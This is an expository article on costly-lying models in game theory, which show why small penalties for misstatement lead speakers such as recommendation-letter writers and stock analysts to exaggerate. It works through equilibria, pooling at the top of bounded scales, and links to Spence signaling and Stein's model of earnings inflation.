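# Costly-lying models and the exaggeration they predict

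## What is a costly-lying model?

A costly-lying model is a game-theoretic model of communication between a speaker who knows a fact and a listener who has to act on it. The speaker wants the listener to believe something better than the truth and is free to say it, but bears a cost that grows with the size of the misstatement. Economists developed these models in the early 2000s for situations such as stock ratings, sales forecasts and earnings reports, where people misstate what they know, usually at some cost to themselves. The best-known result is that a moderate cost leads speakers to exaggerate regularly rather than tell the truth.

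A letter of recommendation has all the parts of a costly-lying model. A professor (the speaker) writes to an employer (the listener) about a student. The *true state*, t, is how good the student is on a scale from 0 to 1, where a student at 0.70 is stronger than 70% of the class. The professor knows t, but the employer does not. After reading the letter, the employer picks an action, a, which is the level of job to offer. It is measured on the same scale, and the employer's best offer is a = t. Suppose the professor writes that the student is stronger than 90% of the class. The literal meaning of those words, which any reader can work out without knowing the professor's motives, is that the state is 0.90. This asserted state is the *claim*.

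The professor wants the student to get a somewhat better job than 0.70 warrants. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) uses such letters as an example, along with inflated grades and the favorable ratings that brokerage analysts give to companies whose banking business their firms want. The *bias*, b, is how much higher the speaker wants the listener's action to be than the action that is best for the listener. With b = 0.10, the professor's ideal offer for a student at 0.70 is 0.80. An offer of 1 would be too high, because the professor doesn't benefit either when a student gets a job far beyond her ability.

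What professors write and how employers read it depend on each other. In an *equilibrium*, no professor gains by writing a different letter, given how employers respond, and employers draw the correct statistical inference from what professors write about which students and make their best offer. Speakers *separate* when different true states lead to different messages, so that the listener can infer the state from the message, and they *pool* when several states share one message. Speakers can separate without being honest. If every professor with a student ranked below 0.90 added exactly 0.10 to the rank, and every employer knew it, employers would learn those students' ranks precisely even though all of those letters contained a false number.

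### Free lies and impossible lies

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) places two earlier ways of modelling such an exchange at opposite ends of a continuum. At one end is *cheap talk*, where messages cost nothing and nobody can check them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) showed that in a cheap-talk equilibrium the speaker reveals, in effect, only which of several intervals contains the true state.

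The standard version of their model makes the arithmetic easy. All states between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action and that side's ideal. Each interval then has to be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.10 there is room for two intervals, from 0 to 0.30 and from 0.30 to 1, and a third would not fit on the scale. Employers offer 0.15 to the lower group and 0.65 to the upper. A professor whose student sits exactly at 0.30 wants an offer of 0.40 and finds the two equally far off, which is what holds the boundary in place. As b grows the lower interval shrinks, and at b = 1/4 it vanishes: from there on, letters convey no information at all. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect steps in the original proof that interval equilibria exist and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

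At the other end is *verifiable disclosure*, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced in separate papers in 1981. Here the speaker can stay silent but cannot say anything false, perhaps because the penalties for perjury or false advertising are too certain and heavy for anyone to risk. The professor with the best student proves it, so an employer who receives no proof infers that the student is not the best and lowers the estimate. The professor with the next-best student then does better to offer proof too, and so on down the class. The result is full revelation, even when the speaker's bias is large. Kartik credits the general version, in which every equilibrium separates completely, to Seidmann and Winter's *Strategic Information Transmission with Verifiable Messages* (1997). It requires that every speaker be able to prove the true state.

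So when the conflict of interest is large, the listener learns nothing in one model and everything in the other. Neither model describes recommendation letters well, because professors can slant a letter but rarely make one up entirely.

A second defect of cheap-talk models is that they don't predict exaggeration. Because messages cost nothing, their wording is arbitrary. If every letter swapped "weak" and "strong" and every employer swapped the readings, the result would be another equilibrium with the same job offers. An analyst can therefore say how much a letter will reveal, but has no grounds for expecting letters to be too flattering rather than too harsh or written in code. Kartik and his co-authors make this complaint, and it is much of the reason for making it costly to send a message whose literal meaning is false.

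### The cost of a false claim

A costly-lying model keeps the players and preferences of the cheap-talk model and subtracts one term from the speaker's payoff:

speaker's payoff = U(a, t) − k · C(m, t)

U is the speaker's benefit when the listener takes action a in state t, and m is the claim. C is the *lying cost*, which depends on the claim and the true state, and k is its *intensity*, a number that scales the cost. With squared losses, the speaker's payoff is −(a − t − b)² − k(m − t)². The listener's payoff depends only on how well the action matches the state. Both sides know b and k, but only the speaker knows t.

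The model's predictions depend mainly on two assumptions about C. The first is that the cost is lowest when the professor tells the truth, and each further step away from the truth adds more cost than the step before. If k = 0.5 and the student is at 0.70, a claim of 0.80 costs the professor 0.005 and a claim of 0.90 costs 0.02, so doubling the lie quadruples the cost. A very small lie therefore costs almost nothing.

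The second assumption is that any further increase in the claim costs less when the true state is better. For a professor whose student is really at 0.85, claiming 0.90 costs only 0.00125, a sixteenth of what the same claim costs the colleague whose student is at 0.70. This difference is why costly claims can carry information that costless ones cannot. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* contrasts lying costs with what economists call burning money, a conspicuous waste that costs every speaker the same whatever the true state. For example, sending the letter by a needlessly expensive courier would cost the professor the same for a brilliant student as for a poor one.

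When k = 0, the model reduces to cheap talk. As k grows without limit, claims approach the truth. This is close to the disclosure model, except that the disclosure model also lets the speaker say nothing. Kartik extends the costly-lying model so that the speaker can stay silent or make vague statements without penalty, as long as they are not false. When the bias is large, the extended model has a family of equilibria that ranges from no information as k approaches zero to full revelation as k goes to infinity.

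Kartik names three possible sources of this cost. One is the chance of a later check, with a penalty if it finds a misstatement, as with random tax audits. The employer who hires the student, sees her work and stops listening to the professor is an informal auditor.

Lying can also be costly because it takes work. A manager who wants to report higher profits has to spend time falsifying the accounts. An earlier manuscript, *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004), describes a sales agent who must forecast demand for the manager who sets his quota. If the forecast departs from his data, he has to adjust figures throughout the report to make it internally consistent, and the bigger the departure, the longer that takes.

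The last is that many people dislike lying. Kartik cites experiments, including Uri Gneezy's from 2005, that suggest an aversion to lying even when it carries no material penalty.

Some of these sources support the assumed shape of C better than others. Kartik calls the rising marginal cost a substantive but natural assumption and shows that it can arise from a fixed chance of detection combined with penalties that rise more than proportionally with the size of the misstatement. The sales agent's extra hours also fit reasonably well. Conscience fits less clearly, since a person who feels equally bad about any falsehood has a lying cost that does not grow with the size of the lie. Even without any of these three sources, a speaker who thinks the listener might be *credulous*, taking claims at face value, can have reasons for restraint that take the same mathematical form.

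### Lying without deceiving, and the reverse

In these models, the cost of lying depends on what the speaker claims and what is true, not on what the listener ends up believing. Kartik grants that a psychological cost of lying might depend on how the listener will interpret the message, but leaves that possibility for later research. Defining the cost this way requires separating lying from deception, which people conflate in ordinary speech. Sobel (2019) defines the two separately in *Lying and Deception in Games*.

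Sobel defines a *lie* as a message whose accepted meaning is that the state is in some set, when the speaker knows that it is not. The definition doesn't depend on the speaker's motives or the message's effects. Many philosophers would also require an intention to deceive. Sobel answers them partly with evidence from the linguists Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight short stories covering every combination of whether a statement is false, whether the speaker believes it is false, and whether the speaker means to deceive. They asked subjects whether each story contained a lie. All three features mattered, but the four stories that subjects most often said contained a lie were the four in which the speaker believed the statement was false.

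A message is *deceptive*, in Sobel's sense, if the speaker could have sent another message that would have left the listener's belief closer to the truth. More exactly, the listener's belief after the deceptive message is a weighted average of the belief the better message would have produced and some belief that gives the true state zero probability.

Lying and deception can each occur without the other. Recommendation letters that overstate a candidate's abilities are lies, but they deceive nobody if employers fully expect the overstatement and correct for it. A professor can also mislead employers without lying, by writing truthfully that a student came first in an exam and leaving out that only two students took it. Sobel borrows the term "paltering" for this use of true statements to mislead.

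Economists do not fully agree on what counts as "deception". Kartik and colleagues reserve the word for inducing a false belief and exploiting it to one's own advantage, which excludes cases where the listener is merely uncertain. Suppose half of all students are good, and professors describe every good student and half of the weak ones as "good". An employer who knows this and reads "good" will put the chance that the student is good at two in three, which is right on average. Yet a professor who writes "good" about a weak student has moved the employer's belief away from the truth, when writing "weak" would have revealed it. Sobel counts this as deception. The narrower definition does not, because the employer is uncertain but not mistaken. Sobel's definition has the advantage that it can apply even when everyone is fully rational. The narrower one fits the common intuition that someone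 who has allowed for a lie has not been deceived by it.

### Where the models came from

The idea that misreporting is costly is older than these models. Work on tax evasion from 1972 included random audits. From the mid-1980s, contract theorists studied agents who could misrepresent what they knew, but generally set the cost of doing so at either zero or infinity. Kartik added a graded cost to the cheap-talk model in his doctoral dissertation at Stanford, and the first version of the resulting manuscript dates from November 2003.

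At that stage lying costs were mainly a tool for choosing among the equilibria of cheap-talk models. These models usually have several, always including one in which the speaker babbles and the listener ignores it, and theorists lacked a good reason to prefer one over another. Kartik proposed adding a very small lying cost and seeing which equilibria survive. An equilibrium fails the test if the speaker in the lowest state would rather have the listener know the truth. In the example with b = 0.10, the professor of the worst student wants an offer of 0.10. Babbling leads to an offer of 0.50, which is worse for that professor than admitting the truth and getting 0, so babbling fails. The equilibrium with two groups leads to an offer of 0.15, which the professor prefers to 0, so it passes. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, took over this part of the project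 and named the condition "no incentive to separate".

Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani wrote a paper in 2002 about speakers who face listeners who are less than fully strategic. Their 2007 article with Kartik replaced both that paper and Kartik's 2005 paper on costly misreporting, and it treats credulous listeners and lying costs within a common framework. Kartik published the 2008 manuscript, his own analysis of lying costs, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* in 2009. The two articles make different assumptions about the range of the true state, and the difference matters a good deal. The state has no upper limit in the joint article, as with the future price of a stock, but runs from 0 to 1 in Kartik's, like a rank in class.

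## Why does a small cost of lying produce exaggeration instead of honesty?

When the cost of lying grows smoothly from zero and listeners take claims at face value, a speaker gains more from the higher estimate that a slight exaggeration produces than the lie costs. Once listeners expect exaggeration and correct for it, they correct honest claims too, so an honest speaker loses out.

Kartik and colleagues work through an example in which the true state can be any number from 0 upwards. It could be the value of a company's share in dollars, which an analyst knows and an investor doesn't. The investor wants an accurate estimate. The analyst works for a bank that wants the company's business, so she would like the estimate to be b dollars higher than the true value, t. Her payoff is

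−(belief − t − b)² − k(claim − t)²

This is the squared-loss payoff given earlier, with the action replaced by the investor's belief, which is their estimate after reading the claim. In all the numbers below, b = 1.

### Why honesty does not last

Suppose every analyst tells the truth and every investor believes it. The investor's estimate is then t, a dollar below what the analyst wants, and the analyst's loss is 1. Now let k = 1 and let one analyst add a cent to her claim. The estimate rises by a cent, which reduces her loss from 1 to 0.9801. That reduction is about 200 times the lying cost of 0.0001.

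A heavier penalty makes the most profitable lie smaller, but no finite penalty eliminates it. Against an investor who believes everything, the best exaggeration is b/(1 + k), which is 50 cents when k = 1 and still about one cent when k = 100. This argument depends on the first cent of exaggeration carrying almost no penalty, so it fails if the penalty rises sharply from that first cent.

Investors who compare past claims with the shares' actual values will notice that claims run 50 cents high and start subtracting 50 cents. This leads analysts to exaggerate more. An analyst whose share is worth $20 now has to claim $20.50 just to get an estimate of $20, and claiming another cent still gains her more than it costs. Her best exaggeration is now 75 cents. If investors subtract 75 cents, it becomes 87.5 cents. Each increase is half the previous one, and the process settles where analysts add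 exactly $1 and investors subtract the same amount.

The model itself contains no such rounds of adjustment, only the equilibrium in which they would end. There the analyst with the $20 share faces these choices:

| Claim | Investor's estimate | Loss from the estimate | Lying cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (honest) | $19 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| $21 (equilibrium) | $20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $22 | $21 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

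If the analyst honestly claims that her share is worth $20, she avoids the lying cost, but her total loss doubles because the investor concludes that it is worth $19. She can't prove that her claim is honest, since an analyst with a $19 share would write the same thing. Exaggerating by $2 would get her exactly the estimate she wants, but the lying cost would cancel the benefit.

If all analysts could commit to honesty, and investors knew it, each analyst would lose only 1. Investors would be no worse off, because they learn the true value either way. In equilibrium, everyone exaggerates at a cost, but the exaggeration deceives nobody. Kartik calls this waste inescapable for the speaker.

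### How far the exaggeration goes

We can find the exact amount of exaggeration by comparing the gain from making a slightly higher claim with its cost. A speaker in state t makes the claim m(t), and we assume that better states lead to higher claims. The listener knows the rule m and uses it to infer the state from the claim.

How much a slightly higher claim moves the listener depends on the slope of the rule, m′(t). If claims rise by $2 for every extra dollar of true value, then an extra dollar in the claim persuades the listener of only 50 cents more value. In general an extra unit of claim raises the belief by 1/m′(t). The speaker's equilibrium belief is t, which is b short of the ideal, so with squared losses a small increase in the belief is worth 2b per unit. The gain from a slightly higher claim is therefore 2b/m′(t) per unit. The extra lying cost is 2k(m(t) − t) per unit. In equilibrium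 the two are equal:

b / m′(t) = k(m(t) − t)

This is the *first-order condition*, which says that no small change to the claim helps the speaker. The left side is positive, so the right side must be too, which requires m(t) to be greater than t. At an honest claim, raising the claim has a marginal benefit but no marginal cost, so speakers exaggerate until the two are equal.

Squared losses make the algebra easy, but the exaggeration result holds without them. Kartik proves for a general class of lying costs that if higher states lead to higher claims, the sender exaggerates at every state in the interior of a range of separating states.

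To find the size of the exaggeration, call it v, so that v = m(t) − t. The slope of the claim rule is then 1 + v′, where v′ is the rate at which exaggeration grows as the state improves. Substituting this into the first-order condition and rearranging gives

v′ = (b/k − v) / v

Exaggeration keeps growing toward b/k, but more slowly the closer it gets, and it never exceeds that level.

It starts at zero. No listener can mistake a speaker in the lowest state for someone worse, so exaggeration would cost that speaker something and protect nothing. Kartik and colleagues mention that there are also separating equilibria in which even this speaker exaggerates. They follow the usual practice in signaling theory of studying the one where the lowest speaker wastes nothing. With that starting point, the solution is

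t = −v − (b/k) · ln(1 − kv/b)

Under the formula, exaggeration reaches half of b/k when the state is only about 0.19 times b/k, and 90% of b/k when the state is about 1.4 times b/k. So exaggeration rises steeply just above the lowest state and then levels off near b/k. If the state had no lowest value, adding exactly b/k in every state would satisfy the first-order condition. The 50-cent and 75-cent rounds described earlier settled at $1 because b/k was 1.

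The next table compares three penalties, with b = 1. The last three columns give the values that speakers approach in high states.

| k | Exaggeration approaches | State where it reaches 90% of this | Lying cost | Total loss | Total loss of a lone honest speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.61 | 4 | 5 | 25 |

The first-order condition rules out gains only from small changes to a claim, but Kartik and colleagues prove that a speaker can't gain from a large change either. In the k = 1 example, an analyst with a $19 share wants the investor to estimate $20, and she could get that estimate by claiming $21. But that claim is $2 above the truth, so it would cost her 4, while her usual claim of $20 leaves her with a total loss of 2. Claiming $21 costs the analyst with the $20 share only 1, and this difference in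 cost lets the investor tell the two analysts apart. The proof covers many payoff functions besides squared ones, though the b/k formula applies only to the squared form.

### A weaker penalty costs the speaker more

The lying cost that speakers incur in high states approaches k · (b/k)², or b²/k, so a weaker penalty leads to a *larger* total cost. Reducing k to a quarter of its value also reduces the cost of any given lie to a quarter, but speakers then exaggerate four times as much. Because the cost depends on the square of the exaggeration, this multiplies it by sixteen, for a net fourfold increase. If the lying cost were a fine, a regulator who cut the fine for every misstatement by three quarters would collect four times as much.

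Speakers as a group would therefore prefer a large penalty to a small one. In high states their total loss is 1.25 when k = 4 and 5 when k = 0.25, and the investor learns the truth in both cases. An individual analyst would still gain from facing a smaller penalty than investors suppose, for as long as investors kept subtracting the usual amount.

The figure b²/k applies only to states well above the lowest one. Differentiating the lying cost kv² and substituting the equation for v′ shows that the cost rises with the state at a rate of 2(b − kv), which is never more than 2b. The lying cost in state t is therefore at most 2bt, however weak the penalty. For a share worth $1, it is about 0.25 when k = 4, 0.71 when k = 1 and 1.22 when k = 0.25, and it approaches 2 as k shrinks towards zero. A weaker penalty still leads to a higher lying cost at every state above zero, but the difference is limited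 near the bottom of the range.

How much of this cost is a loss to society depends on its source. A fine transfers money from the speaker to whoever collects it, but the hours a manager spends falsifying accounts are lost.

### Why the smallest penalty seems to reveal everything

The full-revelation result holds for every positive k, so even when k is one in a million, there is an equilibrium in which the listener learns the exact state. No such equilibrium exists when k = 0. Kartik and colleagues note that the interval result from cheap talk carries over to states without an upper limit, provided the speaker's bias never falls below some positive amount. A penalty too small to notice thus appears to turn vague communication into perfect communication.

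Speakers can make up for a weak penalty by exaggerating more. The marginal cost of lying, 2kv, limits how far they go. In high states v is close to b/k, so the marginal cost is close to 2b whatever the value of k. When k is small, speakers have to move far from the truth before the marginal cost gets that high.

When k is zero, no amount of exaggeration makes the next step costly. Analysts add $1, investors subtract $1, analysts then add $2, investors subtract $2, and the process never settles. With k = 0.01, it settles at an exaggeration of $100. As k approaches zero, the claims grow without bound, so they don't approach any rule that speakers could follow when k is zero.

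This is also why the limit shouldn't be taken literally. With k = 0.0001, an analyst whose share is worth $1 would claim about $142, and analysts with very valuable shares would exaggerate by nearly $10,000, even though they want the estimate to be only $1 too high. Kartik points out that the result depends on speakers being able to inflate their claims without bound, which they can't do if there is a highest possible claim.

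Even without a highest claim, the listener in this equilibrium needs a precise estimate of k when k is small. An investor who believes that k is 0.0125 when it is really 0.01 will subtract $80 from claims that are $100 too high, leaving an error of $20, which is twenty times the bias that caused the exaggeration. When k = 4, the same proportional mistake leads to an error of 5 cents.

The theorem also shows only that a fully revealing equilibrium exists, and speakers and listeners may settle on a different one. Kartik and colleagues acknowledge that, at least in some special cases, there can be pooling equilibria, in which speakers make the same claim in several states. Ottaviani and Squintani had earlier found some when a small enough fraction of listeners is credulous. These equilibria depend on rather implausible assumptions about how listeners would interpret an unexpected claim, and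 Kartik and colleagues think, but don't prove, that a standard test for such assumptions would probably eliminate them. They also note that when a single listener may be credulous, an equilibrium with some pooling can be better for the speaker than full revelation.

The b/k rule is therefore most believable when the penalty is large enough, relative to the bias, that the predicted exaggeration is small compared with the range of possible states. For a $20 share, a predicted exaggeration of 25 cents is plausible, but one of $10,000 mostly shows that the model's assumptions are no longer realistic.

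### Useless education and inflated earnings

Kartik compares the exaggerating speaker to the workers in an older model, Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), who pay for an education that adds nothing to what they produce. One group of workers produces 1 unit of value for an employer and the other produces 2, but employers can't tell the groups apart. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2.

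Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. If that level is between 1 and 2, only the productive workers find it worth reaching, so employers are right to take education as a sign of productivity. A productive worker who skips the useless education, like the honest analyst, is treated as someone worse. She earns 1, but if the required level were just above 1, she could have reached it and kept almost 1.5 after paying for the education.

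Signaling can hurt everybody. If employers ignored education, they would pay every worker the average of what all workers produce. When three quarters of workers are productive, that average is 1.75. With signaling, the productive workers keep less than 1.5 and the others earn 1.

Spence's model allows an escape from wasteful signaling that the analysts don't have. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the Nobel prize that Spence shared, describes a second kind of equilibrium in which employers read nothing into education, nobody acquires any, and everyone earns the average wage. Employers then can't tell workers apart, but nobody wastes anything. In the lying model, telling the truth would minimize speakers' costs and give the listener perfect information without any waste. This would be better than either of Spence's outcomes,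 but it can't last, because if the listener took claims at face value, every speaker would have a reason to inflate them.

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, found the same trap in company accounts. He was arguing against the view, which he attributes to the economist Michael Jensen, that managers who care about their stock price won't sacrifice the future for the present because investors would notice. In Stein's model, a company's earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part, but investors see only the total, which they use to forecast later earnings. Managers can raise this year's total by borrowing from next year's, for instance by skipping an investment that would have paid off, and investors can't see how much the managers have borrowed.

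The first dollar borrowed costs the company nothing in present value, because managers start by giving up projects that would only have earned the normal rate of return. Each further dollar costs more because it means giving up a better project. The cost of lying follows the same pattern, and the consequence is the same. Managers inflate earnings, and investors expect the inflation and subtract it, even when a manager has stopped inflating.

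Stein's formula for the equilibrium shows how large the waste can be. Suppose the normal rate of return is 10%, managers sell a tenth of their shares each year, and an extra dollar of earnings this year raises investors' forecast for every later year by 50 cents. That dollar then adds $5 to the value of the stock. Managers will borrow until the last extra dollar this year costs the company $1.83 next year, even though any cost above $1.10 is a loss. Investors aren't fooled. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer no inflation and no discounting but can't sustain that outcome.

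Correct prices are therefore poor evidence that managers are behaving well. An earlier study found that stock prices usually rise when companies announce more investment, and Jensen took this to mean that managers have no reason to hold investment back. Stein replied that managers who underinvest approve only unusually good projects, so prices would rise when they announced one even if they were turning down many other worthwhile projects.

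Unlike the analyst, Stein's managers don't know the lasting part of earnings any better than investors do. Investors learn nothing from the managers' inflation of earnings, but they can work out exactly what the share is worth from the analyst's claim. Stein regards the two kinds of model as complementary, and later work has combined short-sighted investment with private knowledge. In *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026), managers know whether a fall in their company's value is temporary or lasting. Those who know it is temporary cut investment to raise earnings and show investors that the company is sound, but companies with strong fundamentals don't need to do this. In the analyst's model, by contrast, exaggeration is closest to its maximum of b/k when the share is worth most.

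## What happens when claims have an upper limit?

The analyst could exaggerate the value of even the most valuable share by nearly b/k because share prices have no ceiling. Class rank does have a ceiling, so a professor writing about the best student in the class can't exaggerate at all. Kartik's 2009 article studies this case, in which both the true state and the claim lie between 0 and 1. The employer then no longer learns every student's rank, and how much the employer learns depends on the cost of lying.

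### Running out of higher claims

Kartik proves that speakers can't fully separate, however large k is, if better states never lead to lower claims. The equation for exaggeration from the last section, v′ = (b/k − v)/v, shows why. Exaggeration grows with the state when it is below b/k, and if it starts above b/k, it shrinks towards that level but never falls below it, so it can't return to zero. But it has to be zero at the top of the scale, because nobody can claim more than 1.

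With b = 0.25 and k = 1, for example, a professor who wants to set a student at 0.50 apart from weaker ones has to claim 0.74. For a student at 0.75, the necessary claim is almost 1, and for a student at 0.80, no claim is high enough. A larger k reduces the exaggeration and moves the level at which this happens closer to the top, but there are always some students above it.

When every speaker's lying cost is lowest at the truth, Kartik finds no fully separating equilibrium, even if speakers randomize or sometimes make lower claims in better states. Full separation would be possible with extra room at the top of the scale and a large enough k. For example, if the honest score for the best possible student were 90 on a scale that went up to 100, professors could use the last ten points for exaggeration.

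### Separation below a cutoff, pooling above it

Kartik's second theorem describes an equilibrium with a cutoff. Professors with students below the cutoff separate, using the same inflated claims as before, while those with students above it all make the highest claim. Such an equilibrium exists for every positive k, although the cutoff can be 0, in which case every professor claims to have the best student. If k is large enough, there is an equilibrium with a cutoff above 0.

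A professor whose student is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between the two options. Claiming 1 is a bigger lie, but it brings an offer suited to the average student in the pool, who is better than this one. Since the offer jumps at the cutoff, the claim has to jump too. If claims rose smoothly to 1, a professor just below the cutoff could get a much better offer with almost no extra lying. So nobody makes claims in a range just below 1. In the equilibrium that Kartik constructs, an employer who read such a claim would take the student to be at the cutoff, so the professor would gain nothing by making it.

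To calculate the cutoff, Kartik uses the standard example with equally likely states, squared losses and a lying cost of k(m − t)². (The example in his 2008 manuscript has a minus sign in front of the square. This must be a misprint, because it would reward lying, and both his general assumptions and his formula for the cutoff require the positive sign.) The rule for separating speakers is the one from the last section, rearranged to give the state in which a speaker makes the claim m:

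t = m − (b/k)(1 − e^(−km/b))

Setting m = 1 gives the state at which separating speakers run out of claims:

upper bound = 1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b))

The cutoff can't be higher than this, and with a bias of 0.25 it is lower, because professors with students just below the bound would rather join the pool. If there is a single pool and its cutoff, c, is above 0, then c solves

b² − ((1 − c)/2 − b)² = k[(1 − c)² − (m(c) − c)²]

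The left side is what the professor gains from the better offer. If the professor reveals the student's rank, the offer is b below the professor's ideal, a loss of b². The pool's offer is (1 + c)/2, which differs from the professor's ideal of c + b by (1 − c)/2 − b. The right side is the extra cost of claiming 1 instead of m(c).

The table below gives numerical solutions for b = 0.25. The first row is the cheap-talk case. The employer's average loss is the mean squared difference between the offer and the student's true rank.

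| k | Upper bound | Cutoff | Claim just below the cutoff | Offer to pooled students | Employer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 1/4 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.0001 |

When k = 1, a professor whose student is at the cutoff wants an offer of 0.91. Claiming 0.90 brings an offer of 0.66, which is 0.25 too low, so the loss from the offer is 0.0625 and the lying cost is 0.0592. Claiming 1 brings an offer of 0.83, which reduces the loss from the offer to 0.0064 but raises the lying cost to 0.1153. The total is 0.1217 for either claim.

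When claims have an upper limit, exaggeration no longer grows steadily with the state. With k = 1, it jumps from 0.24 to 0.34 at the cutoff and then shrinks as students improve, because their true rank gets closer to the claim of 1. The biggest lies are about students just good enough to join the pool. The professor with the best student tells the truth, but the employer can't tell that letter from the others in the pool and offers only 0.83.

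The upper limit also reverses two conclusions from the model without one. In that model, a heavier penalty didn't help the investor, who learned the exact value for any positive k. With the limit, the employer learns more as k rises. Kartik proves for this example that once the cutoff of a single-pool equilibrium is above 0, every increase in k raises it.

The other conclusion was that speakers bear a higher lying cost when the penalty is weaker. That can't hold for every k when no lie can be larger than 1, because the lying cost is then at most k. With b = 0.25, the lying cost averaged over all students is about 0.015 when k = 4, 0.042 when k = 1 and 0.044 when k = 1/4. It must approach zero as k falls further towards zero.

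### How large a conflict communication can survive

Cheap talk in this example can convey information only if b is below 1/4. With lying costs, the limit is k + 1/4.

This limit comes from the professor with the worst student. If every professor claimed 1, employers would learn nothing and offer 0.50. The professor with the worst student would then have a loss of (0.50 − b)² + k, compared with b² for telling the truth and getting an offer of 0. Claiming 1 is better only if b is at least k + 1/4. When b is smaller, the professors with the weakest students prefer not to claim 1, and their letters reveal those students' ranks.

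With b = 0.50, for example, cheap talk is useless. If k is also 0.50, professors with students below about 0.16 separate and the rest pool. The employer still learns little about most students, but can identify the weakest ones. For biases from 1/4 up to k + 1/4, every equilibrium of the kind Kartik describes leads to the same offers, so the prediction doesn't depend on which one the players play.

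### Different ways to call a student the best

When the bias is small, some professors in a large pool would not want the offer that goes to the pool's best members. They can avoid that offer by wording their claim differently. "She is the best student in the class" and "she is, without reservation, the best student in the class" assert the same rank, so for any given student they are equally costly lies. The choice between them is therefore cheap talk, and employers can attach a different offer to each. Kartik assumes that the language has many such variants.

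The resulting pools follow the cheap-talk rule that each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. Suppose b and k are both 0.10. Professors with students below 0.32 separate. Those with students between 0.32 and 0.46 use the cooler version of "the best" and get an offer of 0.39, while those with students above 0.46 use the warmer one and get 0.73. A professor whose student is at 0.46 wants an offer of 0.56, halfway between the two offers.

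A single pool is possible whenever k or b is at least 1/4. When the bias b is below 1/4, every equilibrium of this kind has several pools if k is below a threshold, which is about 0.22 for b = 0.10.

### Why the shared claim is the highest one

Nothing so far explains why professors couldn't pool on a claim in the middle of the scale. An equilibrium has to specify what employers would infer from claims that nobody makes, and an odd enough inference can discourage almost any claim. For example, if professors with students between 0.40 and 0.60 all claimed 0.70, and employers took a claim of 0.71 as a sign of a hopeless student, no professor would claim 0.71.

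To exclude such cases, Kartik applies a test from research on inheritance. In *Bequests as Signals*, Bernheim and Severinov (2003) try to explain why more than two thirds of Americans who die leaving several children divide their estates exactly equally. In their theory, the division signals how much the parent cares about each child.

The test, adapted to letters, requires that professors never make a lower claim for a better student and that employers never respond to a higher claim with a lower offer. It also requires that when employers read an unexpected claim, they attribute it to the student whose professor would be willing to make it for the widest range of possible offers.

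Under this test, employers would attribute a claim of 0.71 to the best student in the middle group, the one at 0.60. A professor whose student is at 0.59 gets an offer of 0.50 by claiming 0.70, but could get 0.60 by claiming slightly more, so the group can't last in equilibrium. The same is true of a group at any claim below 1, because in equilibrium the claims just above a shared one are always unused. A group at 1 avoids this problem because no higher claim is possible.

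Kartik proves that every equilibrium that passes the test has separation below a cutoff and pooling at the top, apart from the choice of the speaker exactly at the cutoff. He also proves that at least one equilibrium of this type passes. How convincing this is depends on the test's assumption that higher praise never leads to a worse offer. More common tests don't assume this, but they have only limited power in this model. In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik applied the same test to a model where the speaker can waste money, and cautioned that it was quite a strong requirement there. The assumption seems reasonable for recommendation letters, since it would be very strange for an employer to punish extra praise.

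### What remains when the cost disappears

As k goes to infinity, claims approach the truth. The cost of any given lie grows without limit, while the gain from it stays bounded because offers are always between 0 and 1. The cutoff moves towards 1 and the pool shrinks to almost nothing.

As k goes to zero, the cutoff falls towards zero and the outcome approaches cheap talk, so a tiny penalty barely affects what the employer learns.

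A small lying cost still has a large effect on the wording. When b = 0.10, as before, cheap talk can sort students into those below 0.30 and those above it. If k is no more than 0.0075, the professor with the worst student would rather join the lower group and get an offer of 0.15 than tell the truth. The same two groups then form an equilibrium with lying costs, and every professor writes that the student is the best in the class. So even a very small lying cost can explain why letters are flattering, which cheap-talk theory can't.

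Small lying costs also rule out the cheap-talk outcomes in which the speaker in the lowest state would rather have the listener know the truth. Chen and colleagues call the condition that excludes these outcomes "no incentive to separate", and they prove that the cheap-talk equilibrium with the most intervals always meets it. Under a regularity assumption that holds in the standard example, no other cheap-talk equilibrium does.

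With b = 0.05, there are three cheap-talk equilibria, with one, two and three intervals. In these equilibria, the lowest group gets offers of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.07, in that order. The professor with the worst student wants an offer of 0.05, and so prefers only the offer of 0.07 to admitting the truth and getting 0.

Economists who applied cheap-talk models already tended to pick the most informative equilibrium, but their reason, that it is better on average for both sides, was weak. A professor who already knows the student's rank doesn't care about the average, and there is always some rank at which the professor likes babbling best, meaning the equilibrium in which employers ignore all letters. With b = 0.05, for example, a professor whose student is at 0.45 gets the ideal offer, 0.50, under babbling. Tests based on unexpected messages don't help select an equilibrium in pure cheap talk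 either. Since sending a message doesn't itself affect anyone's payoff, any equilibrium outcome can arise with every possible message in use, so none is unexpected.

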